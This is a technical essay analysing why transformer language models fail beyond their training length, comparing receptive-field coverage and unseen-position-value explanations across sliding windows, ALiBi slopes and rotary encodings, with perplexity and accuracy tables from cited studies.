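The results depend on the choice of a 99% threshold. A 95% threshold would reduce the field in the eight-token example from six tokens to four. If influence decays exponentially with distance, it would shorten any field by about a third. The field for w = 120 would drop from 768 tokens to 500, below 512, and the hypothesis would wrongly predict that the model is stable. A 99.9% threshold would lengthen fields by half, which could put the field for w = 100 above 512 even though that model is stable. Chi and colleagues give no independent reason for choosing 99% and report no fields at other thresholds.

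Such a strict threshold also makes the measure sensitive to faint influence from many tokens. Gradient lengths are never negative, so small values add up instead of cancelling. With 2,047 tokens, the average share is 1/2,047. If each of the 1,535 oldest tokens had just 1.4% of that average, together they would hold more than 1% of the total, and the field would extend past the most recent 512 tokens. A narrow window prevents this by cutting off the oldest tokens completely. In a model without a cutoff, a long measured field can mean that a few distant tokens matter a lot or that many matter very slightly.

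The input length also limits the result. No measured field can exceed 2,047 tokens in this setup, and the theoretical field for w = 320 is nearly twice that. Its empirical field of 1,536 tokens might have been larger with a longer input. At 6.4 window widths, the ratio for w = 120 and w = 160, it would have been 2,048 tokens. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that a related measure depends on input length in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. It counted the smallest set of positions that received 95% of the attention weight. The count grew from about 32 positions with inputs of 2,000 tokens to about 140 with inputs of 32,000, roughly as the square root of the length. These numbers are not comparable with those of Chi and colleagues, because they are based on attention weights instead of gradients and the positions can be anywhere in the text. But they are a reason to report the input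 length with any measured field.

Measuring the field on long texts also makes it hard to separate cause from effect. To find a field longer than 512 tokens, one has to give the model more than 512 tokens, but a model that can't extrapolate already malfunctions on such a text, so the measured gradients may partly reflect the malfunction. For example, a head that receives unfamiliar vectors might spread its attention more widely than it did in training. The long field would then be a symptom of the failure as much as its cause. The retraining experiment reduces this worry, since a training length chosen from the measured field did work, but measuring the field again after retraining would have reduced it further.

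Finally, a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input, which differs from how much the model uses that input. Suppose an output equals x when x is below 1 and equals 1 otherwise. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, yet replacing 3 with 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a token can have a tiny gradient even though deleting it would change the prediction. A large gradient also doesn't show that a token improves the prediction, because a model can be sensitive to irrelevant text.

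Retrieval tests come closer to measuring use. In one experiment, DeLise and Cromelin introduced the secret code with a longer phrase and moved the code ten tokens outside the final window. Muse Glimmer still identified it in 96% of trials, Mistral 7B in 89% and Llama 3.1 8B in 56%, while the two Qwen models were close to the 25% expected from guessing. DeLise and Cromelin point out, however, that a failure to retrieve the code doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the model may hold it in a form that it can't use for that question.

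Sensitivity may be the more relevant of the two quantities for predicting whether perplexity collapses, because distant tokens can disrupt a model's predictions whether or not they contain anything useful. Gradients are a poor guide to whether a model benefits from long texts. Deleting or replacing the older text tests this more directly.

### Why stacked windows fall short of their theoretical field

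The three largest empirical fields are 40% to 54% as large as the corresponding theoretical ones. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. In 2026, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues wrote that the "effective" receptive field of windowed attention is the number of layers times the window, and cited Luo and colleagues, who had found that the effective field of image networks is much smaller than the theoretical one.

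Guangxuan Xiao analyzed the question for windowed transformers in 2025. According to MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, the effective field is proportional to the window and does not grow with depth, because of dilution and residual connections. The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) goes through the derivation. It starts from the assumption of even attention that Deng and colleagues also use. If P_R(d) is the influence of a token d positions back after R layers, each new layer averages over the window:

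P_R(d) = (1/w) Σ_j P_(R−1)(d − j), with j running from 0 to w − 1

This is equivalent to a random walk in which influence moves back by a random number of tokens, from 0 to w − 1, at every layer. When the number of layers R is large, the total distances approximately form a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.29w√R. The post takes two standard deviations, 0.58w√R, as the effective range. For w = 100 and 12 layers, that is about 200 tokens.

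However, this figure measures the width of the bell curve, not how far back the curve lies. In an image network, a kernel extends in both directions, so the curve stays centered on the unit and its width is also its reach. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) could therefore apply the same reasoning to images in *SoLA-Vision*. They studied stacks of linear attention, which needs less computation than ordinary attention. They modeled influence as decaying with distance in both directions and concluded that its range grows with the square root of depth. They also found that replacing the fourth of six linear layers with ordinary global attention raised accuracy from 83.3% to 84.0% on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet image collection.

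A causal window extends only into the past, so each layer moves the center of the curve back by (w − 1)/2 tokens. For w = 100, the procedure of Chi and colleagues would give a field of about 830 tokens with 12 layers and about 1,520 with 24, so the field would grow almost in proportion to depth. Dilution spreads the influence over many tokens but does not by itself keep it close to the most recent token.

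Residual connections do. Like Deng and colleagues, Xiao multiplies the influence by 1 − α at each hop, where α is the share that a token's old vector keeps. Covering a distance d takes at least d/w hops, so influence drops to 1% at a distance of

w · ln(100) / ln(1/(1 − α))

For α = 0.9 this is 2w, compared with 1.5w for α = 0.95. The formula does not depend on the number of layers, but it also leaves out the number of ways the hops can occur. Two hops can occur in any of 66 pairs of layers in a 12-layer model and any of 276 in a 24-layer model. Counting these possibilities gives a random walk that stays in place with probability α at each layer and otherwise moves back by 0 to w − 1 steps. For α = 0.95, 99% of the influence then lies within about 1.75 window widths in a 12-layer model and about 2.5 in a 24-layer model. Residual connections make the field much shorter, but under these assumptions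 it still grows by about 40% when the depth doubles.

The measured fields are longer than this model predicts. For w = 120 and w = 160, Chi and colleagues found 6.4 window widths, while the model predicts 1.75 for α = 0.95 and about 8.3 with no residual connections. Matching 6.4 would require α to be roughly 0.4, far below the typical range. The gap may be partly due to the model's assumption of even attention. A trained head can concentrate on a single token at the far edge of its window and carry information across the whole window in one hop, with little dilution. The two failing models may also have had inflated fields, for the reason given above.

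Influence may also travel less far than the theoretical field allows because much of what helps a prediction may arise in later layers. *CItruS* (2024) notes that language models seem to process particular kinds of information in particular layers. Information that first forms in layer 8 of a 12-layer model has only four layers left, so it can travel at most four windows. The theoretical field counts all 12 layers because it starts from the raw embeddings.

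All six of Chi and colleagues' windowed models have 12 layers, so their measurements show how the empirical receptive field changes with window size but not with depth. The random-walk calculation and Xiao's formula give different predictions for the effect of depth. If the field grows with depth, a window that is stable in a 12-layer model, such as w = 100, could fail in a 24-layer model with the same training length.

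## ALiBi as a gradual window

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) applies a distance penalty that makes older tokens lose weight gradually, whereas windowed attention has a hard cutoff. Chi and colleagues also measured receptive fields in ALiBi models, so coverage can be tested in this gradual case too.

### The penalty and its slopes

The positional bias in ALiBi is −λ(m − n), which gives the scores

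s(m, n) = q_m · k_n / √d_head − λ(m − n) if n ≤ m, and −∞ if n > m

All layers use the same set of slopes λ, one per head. In a model with H heads, the slopes are 2^(−8/H), 2^(−16/H) and so on down to 2^(−8). With eight heads, they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., 1/256. Chi and colleagues' models have 12 heads, so their slopes run from 0.63 to 1/256. Press and colleagues settled on this pattern after trying about ten sets of slopes by hand, then reused it unchanged on other kinds of text. When they let the model learn its slopes, it did not extrapolate well.

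To see how wide a head's window is, suppose that all the content scores q_m · k_n are equal. The weight of a token at distance d is then proportional to e^(−λd), and the most recent D tokens of a long text hold a share of

1 − e^(−λD)

This share reaches 99% at D = ln(100)/λ, or about 4.6/λ.

| Slope | Tokens that hold 99% of the weight | Share held by the last 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9 | 100% |
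| 1/8 | 37 | 100% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 100% |
| 1/64 | 295 | 99.97% |
| 1/128 | 589 | 98% |
| 1/256 | 1,179 | 86% |

An ALiBi layer therefore resembles windowed attention with a different window size in each head. The attention maps in *Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context* show this pattern in a trained model, where heads with smaller slopes have wider windows. The maps mark only weights of at least 0.001, so the heads with the smallest slopes look narrower than they are. With equal content scores, the weights in a head with slope 1/256 fall below 0.001 about 350 tokens back, but a quarter of the head's total weight lies beyond that point.

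Content scores vary in practice, and a high one can offset the penalty. A token that scores 5 points above the others can be 10 tokens further away at slope 1/2 and keep the same weight, or 1,280 tokens further away at slope 1/256. The window is therefore nearly fixed in steep heads but depends heavily on the text in flat ones.

In practice, the penalty can also reduce a weight to exactly zero, as Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Attention Goes Blind*. Once the penalty reaches roughly 90, the exponential is too small for the computer's number format and rounds to zero. With equal content scores, this happens about 175 tokens back at slope 1/2 and about 22,000 tokens back at slope 1/256. They trained 148-million-parameter models with and without a limit on the penalty that prevents this rounding. The limit made no measurable difference to benchmark or retrieval results,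 so the weight it preserves at those distances is too small to matter.

### Flatter, steeper and equal slopes

Chi and colleagues altered the slopes in two experiments, again with 12-layer models and a training length of 512. Each head's slope can be written as 2^(−h). The first experiment added a constant Δ to every h, so raising Δ by 1 halves all the slopes and doubles all the windows. The second experiment gave all 12 heads the same h.

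| Slopes | Flattest slope | arXiv, 512 tokens | arXiv, 1,024 | arXiv, 8,192 | Web text, 512 | Web text, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = −3 | 1/32 | 5.76 | 7.15 | 7.15 | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| Δ = 0 (default) | 1/256 | 5.57 | 5.64 | 5.95 | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| Δ = 2 | 1/1,024 | 5.50 | 5.31 | 5.92 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| Δ = 4 | 1/4,096 | 5.63 | 5.81 | 6.94 | 20.0 | 29.4 |
| Δ = 6 | 1/16,384 | 5.70 | 55.4 | 96.0 | 20.5 | 299 |
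| Δ = 8 | 1/65,536 | 5.70 | 55.4 | 96.0 | 20.5 | 299 |
| All h = 0 | 1 | 9.45 | 9.20 | 9.21 | 32.7 | 32.9 |
| All h = 2 | 1/4 | 6.65 | 7.01 | 7.08 | 22.2 | 23.2 |
| All h = 4 | 1/16 | 5.85 | 8.66 | 8.66 | 19.7 | 24.9 |
| All h = 6 | 1/64 | 5.60 | 25.4 | 31.8 | 19.7 | 165 |
| All h = 8 | 1/256 | 5.70 | 55.4 | 96.0 | 20.5 | 299 |

When every head has the same ALiBi slope, perplexity stays stable on longer inputs only if that slope is steep. At slope 1, perplexity is stable but high. On arXiv papers, it rises by 6% at slope 1/4, by 48% at 1/16, and nearly sixfold at 1/64. As with hard windows, the settings that keep perplexity stable give worse predictions at 512 tokens.

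Diversity in the slopes does seem to help, although Chi and colleagues conclude that the slopes' values matter more, since a shifted set is still diverse and can still collapse. With equal content scores, the default heads attend on average to tokens about 57 positions back, and the heads with h = 6 to tokens about 64 positions back. Despite this small difference, the default model's perplexity rises by 7%, while the h = 6 model's grows nearly sixfold. Eight of the 12 default heads have windows shorter than 190 tokens, whereas every head in the h = 6 model has a window of 295. A likely explanation is that the steep heads keep working much as they did in training when the text gets longer, which steadies the prediction.

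Experiments by Schröder and colleagues also suggest that a model needs both steep-slope and flat-slope heads. They trained models on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested whether they could find a code hidden in a document. Within the training length, accuracy averaged over distances was 0.65 for the model with default slopes, 0.46 for one without steep slopes and 0.45 for one without flat slopes. Disabling the steepest head of the default model reduced its score to zero, while disabling the middle head reduced it only to 0.60. These scores measure retrieval, not stability on longer text, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

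The rows for Δ = 6, Δ = 8 and h = 8 are identical at every length on both datasets, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence because the three models should have very different slopes. The row for Δ = 4 is also odd. With a slope of 1/4,096 and equal content scores, a head attending over 8,192 tokens would put 27% of its weight on the older half, yet perplexity is 6.94 at both 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. If the code kept every slope at or above 1/256, perplexity would level off as it did, and Δ = 8 would be the same model as h = 8. But Δ = 6 would still have two heads with slightly steeper slopes, and Chi and colleagues mention no such limit. A copying error is also possible. Either way, the three rows should count as one result.

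### Why perplexity rises and then levels off

In Chi and colleagues' five-run comparison, default ALiBi's average perplexity on arXiv papers rose from 5.25 at 512 tokens to 5.41 at 1,024 and 5.58 at 2,048, then stayed at 5.58 up to 8,192. The exponential decay of the attention weights explains this rise and plateau.

During training, the flattest head can spread its weight over at most 512 tokens. On a much longer text, about 14% of its weight moves to older tokens, if content scores are equal. The head then outputs a mixture that it never produced in training, and later layers build on it. But tokens more than 1,024 positions back hold only 1.8% of this head's weight, and those more than 2,048 back hold 0.03%, so adding still older text changes almost nothing. With Δ = −3, the flattest slope is 1/32, and perplexity levels off earlier, by a length of 1,024 tokens.

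Chi and colleagues checked this by deleting the stored keys and values of all but the latest 2,048 tokens. With this deletion, ALiBi's perplexity on arXiv papers was 5.59 at test lengths from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, compared with 5.58 at 4,096 and 8,192 when the model kept all keys and values.

The plateau also suggests that Chi and colleagues' models do not divide the penalty by √d_head, which matches Press and colleagues' definition. The formula that Chi and colleagues print does divide it, because it subtracts the penalty before scaling the score. Since √d_head is 8 in their models, this would make every slope eight times flatter. The flattest head would then put over a quarter of its weight on the older half of a 4,096-token text, and perplexity would probably not have leveled off at 2,048 tokens.

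As with hard windows, a plateau says nothing about how good the predictions are. Perplexity also levels off at 96.0.

### Does coverage fit?

For the models with shifted slopes, Chi and colleagues report an empirical receptive field of 768 tokens at Δ = −3 and 2,048 at every other shift. The larger figure is effectively the whole input, so the true fields at those shifts could be longer. All the reported fields exceed the training length of 512, and all these models have higher perplexity at 8,192 tokens than at 512. A yes-or-no version of the coverage hypothesis correctly predicts this increase in perplexity.

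However, the measured receptive field does not indicate whether performance declines slightly or collapses. The default model and the Δ = 6 model have the same measured field, yet perplexity on arXiv papers rises by 7% in the default model and grows seventeenfold in the Δ = 6 model. Chi and colleagues attribute the collapse to too large a gap between field and training length, but the measured gap is the same in both models.

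Ranking the models by field length does not work either. The model with Δ = −3 has by far the shortest field, but its perplexity rises by 24%, over three times as much as the default model's. With Δ = 2, the field is far longer than the training length, yet perplexity on arXiv papers first improves, from 5.50 to 5.31 at 1,024 tokens. This improvement comes from a single training run and does not appear on web text, so it may not be general.

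A graded test would measure what share of the gradient falls on text older than the last 512 tokens. A field above 512 means only that this share is at least 1%. It could be 2% or 40%, which would presumably have different effects. Chi and colleagues use a graded notion themselves when they write that the training length covers "most of" ALiBi's empirical field. They must mean most of the gradient, since 512 tokens is only a quarter of 2,048. To be useful, the share would have to predict how much perplexity rises, including in the awkward case of Δ = −3.

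### Retraining the flattened model

Chi and colleagues also tried to fix the Δ = 6 model by training it on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the length of its measured receptive field. On arXiv papers, the new model's perplexity rose from 4.4 at 2,048 tokens to 6.2 at both 4,096 and 8,192. On web text, it was 15.2, 19.8 and 19.9 at the same three lengths.

The longer training sequences prevented the collapse, since 6.2 is far below 96.0. But perplexity still rises 41%, from 4.4 to 6.2, as soon as the test length exceeds the training length. The model therefore does not extrapolate by their own definition, which requires perplexity to stay at least as good. They describe these perplexities as stable, but that is true only from 4,096 tokens on, where a plateau is expected anyway.

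The jump does not refute coverage, because 2,048 tokens may not have covered the field. A head with the stated slope of 1/16,384 would need about 75,000 tokens to hold 99% of its weight. The perplexities at 8,192 tokens are also identical to those of the retrained model with a hard window of 160 (6.2 on arXiv papers and 19.9 on web text). Two models this different could match by chance after rounding, but the slope experiments also have identical rows, so an error is possible here too.

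### Larger models

Several large models use ALiBi, including BLOOM (up to 176 billion parameters), MPT, Falcon-RW and BTLM. They keep the default slopes, and most were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens or more. If content scores are equal, even the flattest head places 99.97% of its attention weight within a 2,048-token window. These models should therefore extrapolate better than models trained on 512-token sequences.

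Schröder and colleagues tested three ALiBi models, BLOOM-560M, Falcon-RW-7B and MPT-7B, on web documents of up to 8,192 tokens. Perplexity rose very slowly at first, then spiked from around 3,000 tokens, about 1.5 times the training length. *Position Interpolation Improves ALiBi Extrapolation* (Al-Khateeb, Dey and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar limit of 2,500 to 3,000 tokens for BTLM-3B and MPT-7B. Versions of these two models trained on up to 8,192 tokens reached their limit between 9,000 and 10,000 tokens.

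Fixed windows cannot easily explain why the limit moves with the training length, because the slopes are the same in both versions. BTLM has 32 layers and 32 heads, which attend on average to tokens about 50 positions back if content scores are equal. Even without residual connections, the influence on a token after 32 layers would center on about 1,600 positions back, with a standard deviation of about 600. A training length of 8,192 easily covers that range, but the model still fails soon beyond 8,192 tokens. Either high content scores carry influence much further than this calculation allows, or the failure has another cause. Measuring the gradients of such a model would help to distinguish these explanations.

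The amount of training seems to affect how well a model with ALiBi extrapolates. Dey, Soboleva and colleagues (2023), in *BTLM-3B-8K*, compared checkpoints from a single training run. An early one, after 1.2 training tokens per parameter, extrapolated well, although its predictions were poor at every length. The last checkpoint from the phase with 2,048-token sequences could not extrapolate far. They suggest that the model gradually overfits to its training length, and that Press and colleagues saw good extrapolation because they used only 0.4 tokens per parameter. But that figure counts each token of WikiText-103 once, and Press and colleagues trained for 205 epochs, so their model processed about 85 tokens per parameter. Too little training therefore can't fully explain their result, though a small, repeated corpus may have different effects from a large one.

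Al-Khateeb and colleagues also found a partial remedy that needs no further training. When a text is longer than the training length, they multiply every slope by the ratio of the training length to the text's length (L_tr/L_ex). If a model was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, for example, they halve its slopes for a text of 4,096 tokens. This extended the range of the 2,048-token models to about 4,000 tokens and that of the 8,192-token models to at least 16,000. It also roughly doubled the longer-trained BTLM's scores for summarizing documents of up to 16,384 tokens. On a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, its score rose from 7.3 to 16.6 on meeting transcripts and from 8.1 to 14.7 on government reports.

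This is hard to explain by coverage, because flatter slopes widen every window, which should lengthen the receptive field while the training length stays the same. Large shifts of this kind were disastrous in the slope-shift experiment, but that model was also trained with the flatter slopes. Rescaling at test time keeps the penalties within the range seen in training. At slope 1/256, the oldest token in a 2,048-token sequence has a penalty of 8. In a 4,096-token text the penalty would be 16, and rescaling brings it back to 8. Al-Khateeb and colleagues attribute the failure on longer texts to distant tokens receiving lower scores than in training.

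Lower scores for distant tokens would most harm heads that depend on one of them, and many heads depend on the first token. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, found that 31% to 44% of heads in four BLOOM models attend mostly to the first token of a text. Schallon attributes this to the steepest slopes, but the paper's formula gives the affected heads the flattest ones, down to 1/256. Flat slopes make more sense, since the penalty for a token 1,000 positions back is about 4 at slope 1/256 and 500 at slope 1/2. A head that learned to rely on the first token would lose access to it as the text grew past the training length, and rescaling the slopes would restore that access. This is speculative, but it would explain why the point of failure depends on the training length.

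Recent studies that use ALiBi as a baseline report mixed results. *Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context* repeated the 512-token experiment on WikiText-103 and reproduced the original fall in average perplexity almost exactly. The early token curse affects these averages too, so they do not show that the model uses more distant text.

The retrieval tests of Schröder and colleagues measure such use more directly. Average accuracy at finding the hidden code dropped beyond the training length from 0.65 to 0.13 for their own ALiBi model, from 0.62 to 0.10 for Falcon-RW-7B, and from 0.51 to 0.09 for MPT-7B. When they trained models whose penalty grew with the logarithm of distance, and adjusted the slopes to match, accuracy beyond the training length was 0.67.

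## Why sinusoidal and rotary positions fail beyond the training length

Sinusoidal and rotary positions use neither a window nor a distance penalty, and models that use them collapse soon after the input exceeds the training length. Chi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of coverage, because nothing limits the receptive field and so the training length can't be expected to cover it. Another explanation is that longer texts contain position values that never occurred in training. For rotary models, experiments from 2026 suggest that these unseen values cause most of the collapse.

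### Two formulas without a distance penalty

The sinusoidal scheme gives each position m a vector p_m of d numbers, half of them sines and half cosines:

p_(m,2i) = sin(m / 10000^(2i/d)) and p_(m,2i+1) = cos(m / 10000^(2i/d))

With this vector added to the token's embedding e_m, a first-layer head computes, apart from scaling, the score

(W_q(e_m + p_m)) · (W_k(e_n + p_n))

where W_q and W_k are the learned query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms. One depends only on the two tokens, two combine a token with a position, and one depends only on the two positions. Since the learned matrices stand between p_m and p_n, training determines how the last term changes with distance. It may fall, rise or peak at one particular position.

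The rotary scheme, often called RoPE, acts on the queries and keys in every layer. Each head splits them into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns pair i at position m by the angle mθ_i, where

θ_i = b^(−2i/d_head), for i = 0, 1, …, d_head/2 − 1

The base b is usually 10,000 in smaller models. Because the query turns by mθ_i and the key by nθ_i, only the difference affects the score:

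s(m, n) = (1/√d_head) Σ_i |q_i| |k_i| cos((m − n)θ_i + φ_i)

Here |q_i| and |k_i| are the lengths of the two arrows, and φ_i is the angle between them before rotation. All three depend on the tokens' vectors, not directly on their positions.

A cosine oscillates without decaying. Su and colleagues, who introduced rotary encodings in 2021, argued that rotary scores decay with distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues point out in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) that such arguments usually assume constant queries and keys, which are uncommon in practice. They prove that for any query and any distance, some key gets its largest attention weight at exactly that distance. If queries and keys are random, the expected score is zero at every distance. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives some decay from the slowest-rotating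 pairs alone, but finds it much weaker than the decay from an explicit distance penalty.

### How the two schemes fail

Chi and colleagues trained models with both schemes on 512-token sequences and scored them on the same final tokens at every test length.

| Test length | Sinusoidal, arXiv | Sinusoidal, GitHub | Rotary, arXiv | Rotary, GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.8 | 4 | 5.25 | 2.82 |
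| 1,024 | 1,070 | 8,342 | 16.0 | 3.86 |
| 2,048 | 1,784 | 9,179 | 33.8 | 5.94 |
| 4,096 | 18,050 | 11,017 | 72.0 | 11.1 |
| 8,192 | 44,100 | 11,270 | 111 | 20.2 |

On web text, the sinusoidal model's perplexity reached 67,869 at 8,192 tokens, while the rotary model's rose from 23 to 343. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, a common vocabulary size, gives a perplexity of 50,000.

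The rotary model's perplexity on arXiv papers roughly doubles from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens and again from 2,048 to 4,096, and it is still rising at 8,192. The windowed and ALiBi models leveled off, even those that had collapsed. Rotary scores depend only on distance, so going from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens only gives the scored token more old text to attend to. Tokens over 4,000 positions back must therefore still affect the prediction, which supports the claim that the receptive field is not bounded by the training length. This inference fails for the sinusoidal model because a longer input also gives the scored token a new absolute position.

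Vaswani and colleagues preferred sinusoidal vectors to learned ones because they thought the sinusoidal kind might extrapolate. But in the Wikipedia experiments of Press and colleagues, the sinusoidal model trained on 512 tokens improved for only about 20 tokens past that length, held steady until about 50 tokens past it, and then got worse. The rotary model improved for up to 200 tokens past a training length of 512, but only up to 100 past a training length of 1,024. Both models were evaluated on non-overlapping segments, so the early token curse may account for some of the improvement.

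### What the gradients add

Chi and colleagues also applied their gradient measure to two models, one with sinusoidal positions and one with rotary positions, each predicting the 2,048th token of a text. Neither model's gradient was concentrated on the most recent 512 tokens.

In the sinusoidal plot, the cumulative gradient for the model trained on 512 tokens jumps at token 512, 1,536 positions before the predicted token. In a second model trained on 128 tokens, it jumps at token 128. Each model is therefore unusually sensitive to the token at the last position it saw in training. Chi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has overfitted to the position vectors in its training data, as Press had suggested.

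The causal mask is one possible reason for the jump. In a 512-token training sequence, no later token exists to attend to position 512, so only the token at that position attends to it. A head that has learned to find the current token by its position vector might therefore attend to position 512, the last trained position, when the current token is at the untrained position 2,047. This is a guess, but an unbounded receptive field alone would not explain why the jump occurs exactly at the last trained position or why it moves with the training length.

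Chi and colleagues conclude that relative schemes extrapolate better because they cannot overfit to positional embeddings, but rotary positions are also relative and still fail. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) states that the attention score depends only on the offset between two tokens, but the model generalizes reliably only to offsets it saw in training. The wide spread in the rotary gradient plot doesn't establish the cause, because it could be a symptom of the failure, as could the long receptive fields of the windowed models that fail.

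### Two explanations and their premises

The coverage explanation has two premises. The first is that more tokens influence a prediction on a long text than in training, because nothing in the position formula prevents it. The second is that a model cannot properly process a larger number of influential tokens than it was trained on. If both are right, the solution is to limit how far the attention heads reach or to train on longer sequences.

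The unseen-value explanation instead assumes that a model learns to handle only the position vectors or rotation angles that occur in training, and responds unpredictably to others. If so, keeping the values within the trained range should be enough for longer sequences to work, even if every token can still influence every later prediction.

Neither explanation easily accounts for all the results. Three of the six windowed models collapsed without any explicit position values, so a collapse does not require unseen values of this kind, although the positional signal in the models' internal states could also leave its trained range. The sinusoidal jump at token 512 fits the unseen-values explanation much better than the coverage explanation.

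The two causes can also operate together. *Jet-Long* (2026), which presents a method for extending rotary models, describes unseen angles and diluted attention as separate failure modes. Dilution happens because the softmax divides the weight among more keys as a text grows, which leaves more of it on irrelevant tokens. This can occur without unfamiliar angles and is close to the coverage explanation.

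### Which rotary angles are new

Chi and colleagues' heads have 64 dimensions, which makes 32 rotary pairs. Pair i needs 2π/θ_i tokens for a full turn. With a base of 10,000, this is at most 512 tokens when

2π · 10000^(i/32) ≤ 512, or i ≤ 15.3

Only pairs 0 to 15, 16 of the 32, therefore complete a turn within the training length.

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Rotation over 512 tokens | Rotation over 8,192 tokens |
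|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 81 turns | 1,304 turns |
| 15 | 471 | 1.1 turns | 17 turns |
| 16 | 628 | 293° | 13 turns |
| 24 | 6,283 | 29° | 1.3 turns |
| 31 | 47,117 | 4° | 63° |

At a distance of 600 tokens, pair 15 repeats angles from its first turn, but pair 16 has turned to 344°, an angle it never reached in training. Pair 31 turned by at most 4° in training, so its cosine stayed almost constant. At 8,192 tokens it has turned by 63°, which reduces a cosine that started at 1 to less than 0.5.

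These slow pairs matter a lot in at least some models. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that queries and keys have their largest values, on average, in the slowest pairs. They suspect the slow pairs carry information about meaning, because their angles change little from one token to the next. Some heads use the fastest pairs to attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token.

Modern models have a similar share of incomplete pairs. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) calculate in *CoPE* that 29 of the 64 pairs in Llama 3 8B, which has a base of 500,000, do not complete a turn within its original training length of 8,192 tokens. Even if every pair completed a turn, the model might still fail on longer inputs, because training would cover each pair's angles but not every combination of angles across pairs.

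Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* how extra rotation damages attention. In Llama 3 8B, a head's keys and queries form two tight clusters that point in roughly opposite directions, so most scores are negative. The first token's key is unusually short, so its score is near zero and, by default, the highest. The head can therefore direct its attention to the first token when it has nothing to retrieve, a pattern known as an attention sink. Rotation spreads both clusters out. When they start to overlap, ordinary keys get positive scores by accident and take weight away from the first token.

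In all three models tested, the average score between queries and keys began to rise only after the training length, which fits this account. The training length was about 2,000 tokens for OLMo 7B and 8,000 for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. In Llama, the first token's share of attention was stable up to 8,000 tokens and then fell toward zero. That share stayed roughly constant when attention was computed from the same queries and keys without the rotation. This account links the two explanations by proposing that unfamiliar angles give too many distant tokens influence.

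### Separating the two explanations

A good test would let the heads attend at any distance and change only whether long texts produce new angles. If the collapse disappears, unseen angles were responsible. Capping the distance at which a rotary head can attend is less informative because it both shortens the head's reach and removes the new angles.

Wertheimer and colleagues came close to the better test by training one-billion-parameter models on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, with different rotation speeds and no distance limit. The table shows average accuracy on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding hidden facts and counting words.

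| Rotary design | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speeds, all dimensions | 39.7% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Standard speeds, half the dimensions | 43.1% | 0.14% | 0% |
| No slow pairs, all dimensions | 16.0% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| No slow pairs, half the dimensions | 39.2% | 29.7% | 14.3% |
| The same, with adjusted softmax | 39.2% | 35.6% | 30.8% |

The third row uses a lower base, 652, so that even the slowest pair completes about one turn within the training length. This prevented the sudden drop to zero, but accuracy was poor even at 4,000 tokens. Without slow pairs or unrotated dimensions, the model has no stable way to match content over long distances.

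The most informative comparison is between the models in the second and fourth rows, which differ only in rotation speeds. Both rotate half the dimensions of each head and can attend to any distance. In the fourth row, the slowest pair completes two turns within the training length and the fastest takes 32 tokens per turn. Accuracy at 8,000 tokens is 29.7% with these speeds and 0.14% with the standard ones. Unlimited reach was therefore not enough to cause the collapse, but slow pairs rotating to angles not seen in training apparently were.

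The adjustment in the last row sharpens the softmax as the text gets longer, to counteract the dilution from additional keys. It more than doubles accuracy at 16,000 tokens, so dilution accounts for part of the remaining decline. Additional tokens do some harm even without new angles, as the coverage explanation would predict, but the harm is gradual.

The adjusted model's receptive field is probably also longer than its training sequences. If the model could use only the last 4,000 of 16,000 tokens, and the facts it needed were spread evenly, its accuracy would have dropped from 39% to about 10%, but it dropped only to 31%. A receptive field that long would make the model another exception to the claim that models fail without coverage. This is an inference from task scores, because Wertheimer and colleagues measured neither gradients nor perplexity for the model. Measuring both at 16,000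 tokens would show whether the inference is right.

### Extending a trained rotary model

Most practical methods for extending rotary models are based on the unseen-value explanation. They slow the rotation so that the angles in a long text stay within the range seen in training. Let s be the ratio of the new length to the training length.

Position interpolation divides every angle by a factor s. With s = 2, two tokens 1,000 positions apart get the angles that previously belonged to a distance of 500. The drawback is that neighboring tokens also become closer in angle. The fastest-rotating pair of dimensions turns by half a radian per token instead of one.

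Raising the base avoids most of this loss because it leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the others progressively more. NTK-aware scaling, a version of this method, sets the base so that the slowest pair slows by a factor of exactly s.

YaRN leaves the fast pairs unchanged, divides the angles of the slow pairs by s, and blends the two rules for the pairs in between. It also adjusts the softmax. Al-Khateeb and colleagues' slope rescaling for ALiBi is based on the same idea.

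Lowering the base can also help, but only with further training. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) reviews work in which a smaller base improved extrapolation after fine-tuning at a fixed length, because more pairs went through a fuller cycle. It cautions against treating such formulas as hard limits for every model.

YaRN prevents an immediate collapse in accuracy. In Wertheimer and colleagues' experiment, it kept the standard one-billion-parameter model at 35.6% accuracy with 8,000 tokens and 30.3% with 16,000, about the same as their best new design achieved. They add that methods that involve no further training generally degrade beyond four times the training length.

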